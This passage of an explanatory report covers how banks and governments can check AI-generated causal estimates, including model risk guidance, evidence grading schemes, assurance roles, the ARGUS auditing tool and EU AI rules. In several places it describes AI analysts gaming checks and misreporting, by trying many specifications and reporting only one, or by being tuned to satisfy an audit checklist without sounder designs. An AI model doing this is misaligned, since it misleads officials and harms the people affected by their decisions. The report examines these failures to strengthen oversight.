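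The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about −0.3 to 0.5 points, which rules out the claimed 2 points but does not establish that the reminders have any effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.1 points, the bank would need about 600,000 customers in each group. It does not need to run such a trial, because an effect that small would not cover the cost of the messages.

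A correct causal claim can also fail a back-test. Suppose a recession begins, and 5% of customers with reminders default, compared with 7% of the random group without them:

| | Predicted with reminders | Observed with reminders | Random group without reminders | Back-test | Reduction from reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 4% | 4% | 4.1% | Passes | 0.1 points |
| Recession | 4% | 5% | 7% | Fails | 2 points |

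In the recession, the estimated effect was right even though the forecast was wrong. A validator who saw only the first two figures might tell the bank to rebuild the analysis or stop the reminders while they were preventing 2,000 defaults. The back-test would still be the right check for the finance department, which needs to know how many loans will go bad but doesn't need to know why.

The US guidance does not prevent a bank from using a randomized group. The agencies write that outcomes analysis can take many forms, and comparing a model's estimated effect with one measured in an experiment is a natural extension. The danger is that a validator will accept an ordinary back-test as outcomes analysis and skip this comparison. Benchmarking, which compares one model's answer with another's, has a similar weakness, because two models that both ignore missing phone numbers will agree despite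 sharing that flaw.

Sometimes a bank cannot withhold the treatment, for example when the law requires it to send a notice. It could still send the notice a week earlier to a random subset of customers. Claims about the past are harder to test. If an AI report attributes last year's fall in defaults to last year's reminders, the bank can no longer randomize who received them. The validator then has to judge conceptual soundness by asking how customers came to receive reminders and whether they were similar beforehand to customers who did not.

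The employment agency could make the same mistake. If 64% of its new trainees find work, as before, the programme will look like a success, even if 59% of them would have found work without it.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, which it called the first guidance on how examiners should review banks' use of AI. The title comes from the US administration's new term for AI of every kind, including ordinary chatbots. The OCC explains in a footnote that its April guidance already covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the new document is mainly about the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out.

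The framework has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out many of the practices that examiners may consider. For a bank with an AI analyst, they might look like this:

| Topic | What examiners may consider | The bank's AI analyst |
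|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Named executives and owners for each use, a complete inventory, and authority to approve at key stages | The head of lending owns its use for reminders |
| Human control | Whether someone approves each output before use, or monitors the system with a practical ability to intervene | A validator approves each estimate before the bank acts on it |
| Documentation | What the system is for and not for, who may use it, what data it may access, and when a person must step in | It may estimate effects on defaults but may not change the outcome after seeing results |
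| Independent challenge | More independent validation where failure would do more harm | Validators who do not report to the head of lending test it |
| Risk tier | Consequences, reversibility, autonomy, effects on customers, and other factors | High for a change in lending policy, low for a draft that nobody will act on |

The documentation row concerns the system's permitted use. The bank would also need records of each analysis, like the log described for the employment agency.

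#### How the risk tiers treat advice

The OCC suggests basing a system's risk tier on the consequences of failure, how much authority to act the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it, rather than on how sophisticated its technology is. This is a better starting point than the April footnote, which excludes systems because of their technology.

The OCC points out that a simple agent with permission to initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. This example could mislead a bank about causal reports. An AI analyst that only drafts reports can't send a reminder or change a loan, so a bank that focused on autonomy would put it in a low risk tier. But if the board changes its lending policy because of a report, that report may affect more customers than the transaction agent would. A bank can avoid this mistake by basing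 the tier on the decision that depends on the report, and raising the tier when someone finds a new use for the report.

The framework also distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone uses it, and a human on the loop, who watches the system and can intervene. A causal report nearly always has a human in the loop, because somebody has to read it and decide whether to act on it. Reviewers miss many hidden errors, so an examiner would learn more by asking what that person checked and how often they had sent a report back than by confirming that there was a reviewer.

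#### What the framework requires

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework for examiners sets no new expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Under the framework, examiners should adjust their work to the materiality of each use and to the bank's size and complexity. They should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, so an AI error in a lending decision remains a lending risk.

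Banks will probably read the guidance closely and prepare answers to the questions examiners may ask. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it does not bind them like a rule. This should lead more banks to name owners and keep inventories, but it could also encourage them to produce paperwork for all sixteen components and spend little time checking whether the reminder estimate is right.

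The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. If a bank attached only that statement to its reminder analysis, an examiner would still need to ask most of the important questions.

### The state examiners' playbook

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). These banks account for a much smaller share of the country's banking business, because the biggest banks are mostly national banks. In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the state agencies' umbrella group, published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI.

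PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that the state regulators' AI exam playbook covers generative AI systems that remain outside the federal model risk guidance. The playbook may matter most for small banks, since most of them also fall below the $30 billion threshold. By mid-November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that regulators were giving banks and other financial companies more concrete expectations for documenting how they use AI, manage its risks and protect consumers.

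A small state bank may therefore face more detailed questions about its AI analyst than the federal guidance alone would suggest. It may also have more trouble answering them, because the information it needs often belongs to the vendor.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Regulators in other countries have drawn the boundary differently. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its principles in Supervisory Statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published a revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025.

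| | Who it applies to | How it treats generative AI | What it adds for a causal report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Excludes it | Clear conditions for effective challenge |
| PRA, SS1/23 | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | Does not exclude it, and counts methods with qualitative output as models | A senior manager answers for model risk management |
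| OSFI, E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Includes AI and machine learning in the definition of a model | The risk rating can take account of a model's autonomy |
| MAS, 2025 proposal | All financial institutions | Covers generative AI and AI agents by name | The risk rating considers how much the institution relies on the AI |

The PRA's definition of a model would cover more AI-written reports than the American one, because it does not require the output to be a number. A report that concludes "reminders reduce defaults" could qualify even without an estimate. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based calculations that are not models. A bank would therefore find it harder to argue that subtracting one default rate from another needs no validation.

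British supervisors are also the clearest about who is responsible. Under SS1/23, a bank should give overall responsibility for model risk management to someone covered by the Senior Managers Regime. That manager need not approve every analysis, but would find it hard to justify the AI analyst's absence from the bank's model inventory.

OSFI defines a model as any application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI methods, that processes data to generate results. This covers an AI analyst more clearly than the PRA's text does. Until the definition takes effect, Canadian banks have the guideline OSFI wrote in 2017, before generative AI was in common use.

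The MAS proposal comes closest to covering the risks of an AI-generated causal report because it adds reliance to the familiar risk-rating factors of impact and complexity. An AI analyst that only drafts reports has little autonomy, but reliance on it is very high if the board uses its estimate without any other evidence. Any bank could add reliance to its own risk ratings.

International standards may bring these approaches closer together. In remarks that the Regulatory Dispatch (2026) reprinted in July, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, discussed the Financial Stability Board's consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. The board coordinates financial regulators across countries, and Bowman expected its final report later in 2026.

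### For and against the US exclusion

The agencies said they excluded generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changes quickly. SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, but detailed instructions for the AI models of early 2026 would have become outdated within months. The usual validation methods are also poorly suited to these models. A validator can examine each assumption in a regression, but no bank can do the same for a general-purpose language model whose developer keeps the training data secret and whose answers vary from run to run.

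A broad definition could also waste effort. Bank employees use chatbots to tidy emails and summarize meetings, and a validation team that had to list and test every such use would have less time for the models that set lending policy. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Bowman has argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can apply to these systems.

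These are good reasons not to validate a language model as if it were a credit score, but weaker reasons to exclude the whole category. Banks can already use materiality ratings to ignore trivial uses, such as a chatbot that tidies emails, so excluding reports that change lending policy saves no effort on those uses. Principles such as effective challenge don't go out of date quickly either, and the agencies kept that one almost unchanged from 2011. Regulators in Canada and Singapore faced the same pace of change and chose to cover generative AI with general principles.

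The exclusion also treats similar work differently. An employee and an AI analyst might produce equally influential claims that reminders prevent defaults. The guidance clearly covers the employee's regression, but whether it covers the AI analyst's work depends on how the bank reads a footnote. The AI analyst's work arguably needs more challenge, because AI analysts can try many more specifications before reporting one.

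Opponents of the exclusion also worry about who is accountable. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, asks whether a bank could name the individual accountable for every AI agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". In September 2026, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

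Both sides may overstate how much the footnote changes. A bank gains little legal protection by moving its analysis outside guidance that it could already ignore without criticism, and it can still face supervisory action for unsafe practices. The OCC's framework has since narrowed the gap for national banks, and the playbook has done so for state banks. The footnote probably has more influence inside banks. A chief risk officer who wants to hire validators for AI-written analysis has to persuade colleagues who can point out that the model risk guidance does not cover it.

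American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* advises banks to build their controls "around the risk, not the footnote". A bank could apply this advice to causal claims by requiring validation of any estimate that a major decision depends on, whether it came from a regression, a spreadsheet or a chatbot. The reminder policy would then need a named owner, a validator with the power to delay it and, where the law allows, a random group of customers who get no messages. The employment agency could adopt the same rule without waiting for a regulator, although no bank examiner would check that the agency follows it.

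## Evidence standards in government

Governments have two kinds of rules for checking causal claims. Evidence standards grade a claim mainly by the design of the study behind it. Assurance rules specify who must check an analysis before an official relies on it.

Evidence standards focus on study design because reviewers cannot detect bias from a result alone. An estimate of 23 points looks the same in a report whether or not it is biased, but a reviewer can find out whether caseworkers or a lottery assigned the training places.

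### How the What Works Clearinghouse rates a study

The What Works Clearinghouse, part of the US Department of Education, has reviewed research on teaching methods, school programmes and education policies since 2002. In version 5.0 of its handbook, the What Works Clearinghouse (2022) sets out three ratings. A finding meets standards without reservations, meets them with reservations, or does not meet them. Certified reviewers, who have to pass an exam, work through four steps:

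1. Outcome and confounding factors. The study must measure the outcome reliably and in the same way for both groups. The measure must not favour one group by design, as a count of jobs would if it included work placements that came with the course. Reviewers also look for a "confounding factor", which here means a difference with no overlap at all. If every trainee came from one job centre and everyone else from others, the study fails immediately.
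2. Assignment. In a randomized trial, chance alone must decide who gets the treatment, and everyone must have some chance of being in either group. Sorting people by surname or birthday does not count. If staff or participants chose, the study can't get the top rating, however good its statistics are.
3. Attrition. In a trial, reviewers check how many people have no recorded outcome, and whether the share differs between the groups.
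4. Baseline equivalence. Studies without random assignment, and many trials with high attrition, must show that the groups were similar at the start.

Attrition can bias a result even when people are assigned by a fair lottery. Suppose the employment agency draws lots, the training has no effect, and 500 of the 1,000 people in each group find work. If 200 jobless trainees then stop answering the agency's letters, its records show 500 of 800 trainees in work (62.5%), compared with 50% of the other group. This false effect of 12.5 percentage points is enough to clear the agency's threshold. Overall attrition is only 10%, but the difference between the groups is 20 points. Reviewers look up both figures in a table and call attrition high if it could bias the result by 0.05 standard deviations or more. The HHS Office of Population Affairs (2023), part of the US health department, describes the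 use of the same attrition standards in a review of teenage pregnancy prevention programmes.

An analyst can also undermine random assignment by counting only the trainees who finished the course. The Clearinghouse then treats the study as if it were not randomized.

The baseline step has two cut-offs, measured in standard deviations:

| Difference between the groups at the start | Result |
|---|---|
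| Up to 0.05 | Passes |
| More than 0.05, up to 0.25 | Passes if the analysis adjusts for the difference |
| More than 0.25 | Fails, even if the analysis adjusts for it |

For a yes-or-no characteristic, reviewers convert the two percentages into a comparable figure:

g = ln(odds in one group / odds in the other) / 1.65

In the agency's records, 80% of trainees and 20% of the others had worked recently. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for trainees and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the others, so the odds ratio is 16. Dividing its natural logarithm, 2.77, by 1.65 gives g = 1.68, nearly seven times the upper limit.

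### Rating the agency's report

The Clearinghouse reviews only education, but its steps suit a job-training programme as well. A reviewer who applied them to the AI report would soon run out of information:

| Step | What the reviewer needs to know | What the AI report gives |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What counts as finding work, and whether the agency recorded it in the same way for everyone | Two percentages, 64% and 41% |
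| Confounding factor | Whether trainees and others came from the same offices and the same period | Nothing |
| Assignment | Who chose the trainees, and how | Nothing |
| Attrition | If there was a lottery, how many people entered it and how many have outcomes | 1,000 people in each group, with no starting numbers |
| Baseline equivalence | Work history or earlier employment in each group | Nothing |

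The 23-point estimate does not meet the standards. The corrected estimate is 5 points whether the analyst adjusted for work history with a regression or by reweighting the untrained people to match the trainees, but its rating depends on which method the analyst used, a detail few managers would notice. With regression, the groups still differ by 1.68, and the study fails. With reweighting, reviewers following the handbook use the same weights when they compare the groups at the start. Both groups then have 80% with recent work, the difference is zero, and the study can meet the standards with reservations.

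The Clearinghouse rates the effect separately from the design. Because the interval around the 5-point effect runs from −1 to 11, the finding would probably count as "uncertain effects". The description "meets standards with reservations, uncertain effects" would give a director a much better idea of the evidence than "23 points".

These ratings do little to prevent selective reporting. Since version 5.0, reviewers combine a study's main findings on similar outcomes instead of taking the best one, so an official who reported both 5 and 11 points would not get credit for the 11 alone. But the Clearinghouse leaves preregistration to a separate set of principles, and an official could run 100 analyses of data from a real lottery, report one, and still get the top rating.

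### GRADE and the Maryland scale

Reviewers using GRADE, a system from medicine, rate the whole body of evidence on an outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts low. Reviewers then lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, signs of unpublished studies, or indirectness, meaning the evidence concerns different people or outcomes from those in the decision. They can raise it in a few cases, such as when an effect is very large.

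Criminologists at the University of Maryland devised the Maryland scale in the 1990s to rate a study's method from 1 to 5. Britain's What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth uses a version of it. In that version, a raw comparison gets 1, a comparison with good control variables 2, a difference-in-differences study 3, a study that relies on near-random variation in who receives the treatment 4, and a randomized trial 5. The centre's evidence reviews include only studies at level 3 or above.

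| | What Works Clearinghouse | GRADE | Maryland scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 points, raw comparison | Does not meet standards | Very low | 1 |
| 5 points, reweighted for work history | Meets standards with reservations, at best | Low or very low | 2 |
| A lottery with little attrition | Meets standards without reservations | High, unless there are other problems | 5 |

Applying any of the three schemes would have given the director a warning about the 23 points. GRADE is the most useful when a sound analysis covers the wrong population, because its reviewers would mark the estimate down for indirectness. The Maryland scale is the quickest to apply and the easiest for an AI-written report to satisfy. A careless reader might give a report a 3 just because it names difference-in-differences as its method.

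### Who assures analysis in the UK

A director can use a grade to judge how far to trust a design, but someone still has to check the work. The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), the UK civil service's guide to quality assurance, divides this job among four roles. The first edition appeared in 2015 after a review of the models that departments relied on. The June 2025 edition adds guidance on AI and other "black box" models, whose workings users cannot see.

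| Role | Main duties | At the employment agency |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Asks for the analysis, explains what it is for, and accepts it as fit for purpose | Head of the training programme |
| Analyst | Designs and carries out the analysis, and does the first checks | The employee who uses the AI analyst |
| Assurer | Reviews those checks, adds others and reports errors | A statistician in the evaluation unit |
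| Approver | Scrutinizes the work of both and confirms that the assurance was appropriate | The director |

A team can fill a role, but one individual must be accountable for it. One person may hold several roles in a quick analysis, but never both analyst and assurer. An employee who asks a second AI model to check the first model's work is still the analyst, so the agency needs another person as assurer.

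The guide also distinguishes verification, which is checking that an analysis meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that it suits its purpose. If the employee had asked only for a comparison of trainees with others, the 23-point figure would pass verification because the arithmetic was right, but it would fail validation because the agency needed the effect of training.

The *AQuA Book* is non-statutory guidance that uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice that a department must follow or explain why it did not. All analysis "shall be assured", and the analyst and assurer "shall" be independent of each other, but most of the detailed duties are only a "should". The amount of checking depends on the risk, and should be greater when the method is new, the public will feel the effects or the decision rests on one analysis, as the expansion does. If there is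 no time for proper checks, the analyst should say so in writing.

The accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for a department's spending, is accountable for having suitable assurance processes. A department that hires an outside firm remains accountable for meeting the guide's requirements.

Departments have to find the assurers themselves. The tax authority, HMRC, has a small team that reviews a sample of its most important models. The energy department trains staff on a model containing deliberate errors. These arrangements do not catch every error. The Department for Education made an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25, then commissioned and published an external review of how its checks had missed it.

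The UK Government's *Magenta Book*, its guidance on evaluation, calls for proportionate evaluation of every policy, programme and project. But evaluation is mandatory only in some cases, such as when a regulation contains a duty to review it, so an ordinary training programme could easily go unevaluated.

The Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office set up in 2021, led the May 2026 revision of the Magenta Book, according to the UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026). The task force's published strategy runs to 2029. The new edition makes transparency the default and encourages departments to preregister evaluations, for example in the task force's registry.

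### Rules for US agencies

The United States relies more on legislation. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, which became law in January 2019, requires 24 large federal agencies to name an evaluation officer, chosen for expertise and without regard to political affiliation. The agencies must also publish a plan of the questions they want to answer and a yearly list of significant evaluations. In 2020 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the president's behalf, added five standards for evaluations: relevance and utility, rigour, independence and objectivity, transparency, and ethics.

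An evaluation officer does not have to approve every analysis an agency uses. If an official asks an AI analyst a question and a deputy secretary acts on the answer a few days later, the work may never count as an evaluation. The British rule that all analysis needs an independent assurer suits that case better.

The Information Quality Act, a short provision in a spending law passed in December 2000, covers information that federal agencies disseminate to the public. Under OMB's guidelines, agencies should publish influential statistics with enough detail about data and methods for a qualified outsider to reproduce them. People affected by wrong information can ask the agency to correct it. If a US agency had published the 23 points, a job-seeker who lost a service because of them could have filed such a request. But the same agency would have decided the request, and the Act would not cover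 an unpublished internal report.

President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, lists nine principles for science that federal agencies conduct or use. They include reproducibility, openness about error and uncertainty, unbiased peer review and acceptance of negative results. With some exceptions, agencies must publish the data and models behind influential scientific information. An official who followed these rules would find it hard to report the 11-point result without mentioning the other 99 analyses.

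Many scientists objected to the order's enforcement rather than its principles. A senior appointee chosen by the agency's head oversees how alleged violations are handled, and the process can lead to scientific information being corrected. That appointee belongs to the administration whose policies the science may support or undermine, so in Bovens's terms the forum is too close to the actor. The order also gives outsiders no right to sue, and a later president can revoke it.

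These rules do not guarantee that an agency has enough staff to apply them. In February 2025, people familiar with the Education Department's programmes said the administration had cancelled contracts for programmes including the Clearinghouse, according to Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025). *FY26 Offers Hope for IES and the Science of Reading Hearing* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies, puts the value of cancelled contracts across the Clearinghouse's parent institute at $900 million. Professional staff at the institute's statistics centre fell from about 100 to 11.

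The Clearinghouse survived and completed 271 new study reviews between October 2025 and early February 2026, according to the blog Education Research Report (*What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) new study reviews*, 2026). By August, its parent institute was awarding research grants again (Education Week, 2026). Its future role is less certain because a report summarized in AERA's *Reimagining IES Report Offers Recommendations for “Relevance and Renewal”* recommends that it focus on practice guides and tools.

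### AI in evidence reviews

The *Magenta Book* now has guidance on AI. According to the UK Government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026), evaluators should disclose their use of AI, along with its risks and limitations. They should never enter personal or sensitive data into an AI system without explicit approval. People remain essential for designing methods, interpreting findings and assuring quality. The summary also warns that AI could have a "homogenising" effect if every department used the same few models.

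The appeal of AI is clearest in evidence synthesis, the work of combining many studies. A trained person needs five to six hours to extract the data from one study, according to *Evidence Aggregation* by BITSS, a research transparency initiative. At that rate, a review of 300 studies takes one person about a year. To speed this up, BITSS and a laboratory at Northwestern University are building a database called DEVIDENCE. A language model extracts each treatment effect, code re-reads the figure at its source, a second model checks it against the paper, and a person validates the record. There are no results yet, so the error rate is unknown. Even perfect extraction would reproduce any bias in a paper's estimate.

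The Federation of American Scientists' *Getting 'What Works' in Education into the Hands of Teachers and Students* argues that continuously updated "living" reviews are feasible for large federal agencies, but that cancelled contracts and staff dismissals left the Education Department's institute unable to begin them. AI could do some of the lost work, but it could not easily replace the experienced staff who knew when to distrust a study.

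#### An AI auditor for climate-policy studies

Judging a study's design is harder than copying its results. Many studies of carbon prices and emission limits use difference-in-differences, which relies on parallel trends and several other assumptions. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a tool that checks how well a paper supports these assumptions. ARGUS covers eleven points, including spillovers between regions and other policies introduced at the same time. For each point, it searches the paper for relevant passages and uses a language model to judge whether they are adequate. If it finds no relevant passages, it returns "unknown".

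| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 11 flaws, planted one at a time in an invented environmental study | Found 8 (73%), compared with 2 for a keyword search |
| 33 further variants | Found 89% of flaws written into the text and 45% of those made by deleting a section |
| 26 economics papers | Answered "unknown" on about 40% of points |
| 5 papers that two people had also rated | Harsher than the human rating on 25 of the 33 points it judged, and never more lenient |

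The first result is less impressive than it sounds. The full system missed three of the 11 flaws when its search returned nothing and it declined to judge, while a simpler version that gave the model the whole text for each point found all 11. Declining is better than guessing, but on the five real papers "unknown" usually meant that the search had failed. ARGUS declined on 22 points, and both human readers had found relevant evidence on 19 of them.

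Zhang and colleagues then softened the harsh ratings that were based on weak search results. Agreement with the human ratings rose from 8 to 25 of 33 points, one fewer than if a program had always answered "medium".

Most of the tests used GPT-4o, an old model. A newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, found every flaw written into the text, but it also raised a false alarm about the sound version in 18 of 22 comparisons. None of the real papers was a climate-policy evaluation in the narrow sense, so the tool's accuracy on the studies it was built for is unknown.

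For now, an assurer could use such a tool to draw up questions, but not to pass or fail a study. The tool also checks only what a paper reports. An AI analyst can write a fluent paragraph on all eleven points of the checklist, and a system that produces papers in bulk, such as Project APE, could be tuned to satisfy it without making its study designs any sounder.

### An official report with invented sources

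People can spot some failures without statistical expertise. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The review examined the computer system that automatically penalizes job-seekers who miss their obligations. It reported that the system had defects and that the department could not properly trace the system's rules back to the law.

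Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a colleague with a book that did not exist. He found other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment in a Robodebt case, and alerted the press. Deloitte corrected the review, and the department published the new version in October. Unlike the original, it disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

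Deloitte did not say AI had caused the errors, although invented books and quotations are typical of language models. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may well be right, since Deloitte had examined the system itself, and false footnotes do not change whether the software had defects. But the invented quotation supported a legal point, and a review has little except its sources to support such points. Readers also had no way to tell which other passages had come from the AI tool.

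Someone at Deloitte or the department could have discovered that the cited book didn't exist with a quick library search. Under the *AQuA Book*'s approach, the department would have had to ensure that an assurer independent of the authors did such checks, even though it had paid an outside firm for the review. Instead, an outsider with no formal role did the checking for free, which was possible only because the department had published the review.

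### Strict standards and unevaluated policies

If standards accept only trials and near-trials, most policies will never have eligible evidence. A government cannot easily assign a national tax change at random, and a small programme may not justify a large study. The Clearinghouse also excludes some designs that it considers potentially credible, such as long series of measurements without a comparison group, because it has not yet written standards for them. An official who reads "no eligible studies" may wrongly conclude that a policy does not work.

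Standards can also distort what governments study. John Easton, a former director of the Clearinghouse's parent institute, told Education Week (2024) that its focus on individual programmes could mislead school leaders. Easton's research pointed to broader conditions, such as strong principals and collaboration among teachers, which are harder to test one at a time.

AI analysts can estimate the effect of any programme for a few dollars, but many of the programmes they approve may not work. Suppose that 30 of a government's 100 programmes work. An AI analysis approves 80% of those that work and 50% of those that don't, because participants are often people who would have done well anyway. Of the 59 programmes it approves, only 24 (41%) work. A minister who expanded all 59 would waste money on the other 35, with a favourable report to support each decision.

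The same analyses could still help the government decide which programmes to test properly. Suppose it can afford ten trials, and each trial detects a working programme 80% of the time. If it chooses the ten at random from all 100 programmes, it will find 2.4 working programmes on average, compared with about 3.3 if it chooses from the 59. This gain disappears if the bias instead makes programmes look worse than they are, as often happens with programmes for people with the poorest prospects. The government should therefore reserve a few trials for programmes that the AI rejected.

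Weak evidence is better than none if officials can see that it is weak and the decision is easy to reverse. Printing a grade for the evidence next to the estimate would help officials see its weakness. To make the decision easier to reverse, the agency could treat the expansion as a test. If 2,000 people apply for the 1,000 new places, it can allocate them by lottery. If the test then produced an estimate of 5 points, the interval would be about 1 to 9, entirely below the threshold of 10, and the agency would know not to expand the programme again.

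## Laws and regulatory guidance on AI decision support

Few laws on AI would require the employment agency to check the 23-point estimate before expanding its programme. Most protect people against decisions about them individually, such as a refused loan or a rejected job application. These laws cover AI decision support, meaning AI output that informs a decision a human formally makes, but usually only when the output is about a specific person.

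Two decisions at the agency fall on different sides of that line. In the first, the director adds 1,000 training places because an AI report estimates the effect of training at more than 10 points. In the second, caseworkers choose among the 2,000 people who apply for those places. An AI system scores each applicant by how many points training should raise their chance of finding work, and caseworkers offer places to those with the highest scores. One man who lost his job two months ago scores 2 and is refused. His score is also a causal claim, because it comes from an estimate that training adds 12 points for people without recent work and 2 points for people with it.

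A legal duty can depend on the subject of a decision, its effect on a person, or how much weight the decision-maker gives to the AI output. Duties under the EU's AI Act depend first on the subject, and those under EU data protection law depend first on the effect. The main American rules depend largely on the weight given to the AI output. No real agency would face all of these rules, since they come from different jurisdictions.

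### The subject of the decision: the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products such as medical devices. The others are high-risk because their provider, the company that develops and sells them, intends them for a purpose listed in an annex to the Act. These purposes include selecting job candidates, deciding who gets into vocational training, and judging who qualifies for essential public benefits and services. The system that scores the agency's applicants is very probably high-risk. Estimating the effect of a policy is not on the list, so the AI analyst that produced the 23-point estimate is not high-risk, however many people the expansion affects.

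A system with a listed purpose is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating individuals from their personal data, as with the applicant scores. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

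The high-risk rules divide the work between the provider and the deployer, which is the organization that uses the system:

| Duty | Who owes it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Provider and deployer | The provider builds in automatic logs, and each keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Provider and deployer | The provider makes it possible to understand and override the output, and the deployer assigns suitable people |
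| Input data | Deployer | Data under its control must be relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | Before first use, they describe who is affected, the possible harms and the planned response, and notify a regulator |
| Notice | Deployer | It tells people that it uses the system in decisions about them |
| Explanation | Deployer | On request, it explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

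The agency owes the last two duties to the applicant. Regulators enforce the others, and the applicant may never see the logs or the impact assessment.

The Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk AI system to have competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support", according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias. Assigning oversight to a colleague with ten minutes and no data would fall short of this standard, although the Act does not mention time and an agency could argue about what "support" includes.

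#### When a user becomes the provider

The agency might also use its general-purpose AI analyst to score applicants, although the vendor sells it only for data analysis. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* explains that an organization becomes the provider of an ordinary system when it gives that system a high-risk purpose. The organization then takes on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and built-in logging. Few employment agencies could meet those duties alone.

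The original vendor must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access. But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the vendor doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Vendors have an obvious reason to put this restriction in every contract. The agency should therefore check for it before buying, because it could end up with all of the duties without getting the information from the vendor.

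#### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU's legislators argued that keeping the original date risked increasing costs significantly because technical standards and national authorities were late.

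The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list that chapter among the exceptions, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions that rely on a listed high-risk system, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. If the agency refused the applicant today, he could claim an explanation under the Act, but the agency would have a good argument that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027.

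A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can also keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This relief may not last long for AI products, since replacing the underlying model is probably a significant change. The 2024 Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

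One duty already applies to both of the agency's decisions. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use it. The amendments weakened this duty, and employers no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a sufficient level. The agency could comply by offering a short course on common errors by AI analysts. A course that covered missing control variables might improve the expansion decision more than the rest of the Act would.

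### The effect on a person: GDPR Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an argument that companies supplying scores had been able to make for years, that they decided nothing because their customers made the decisions.

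#### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

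The Court applied three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically.
3. It must affect the person significantly. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

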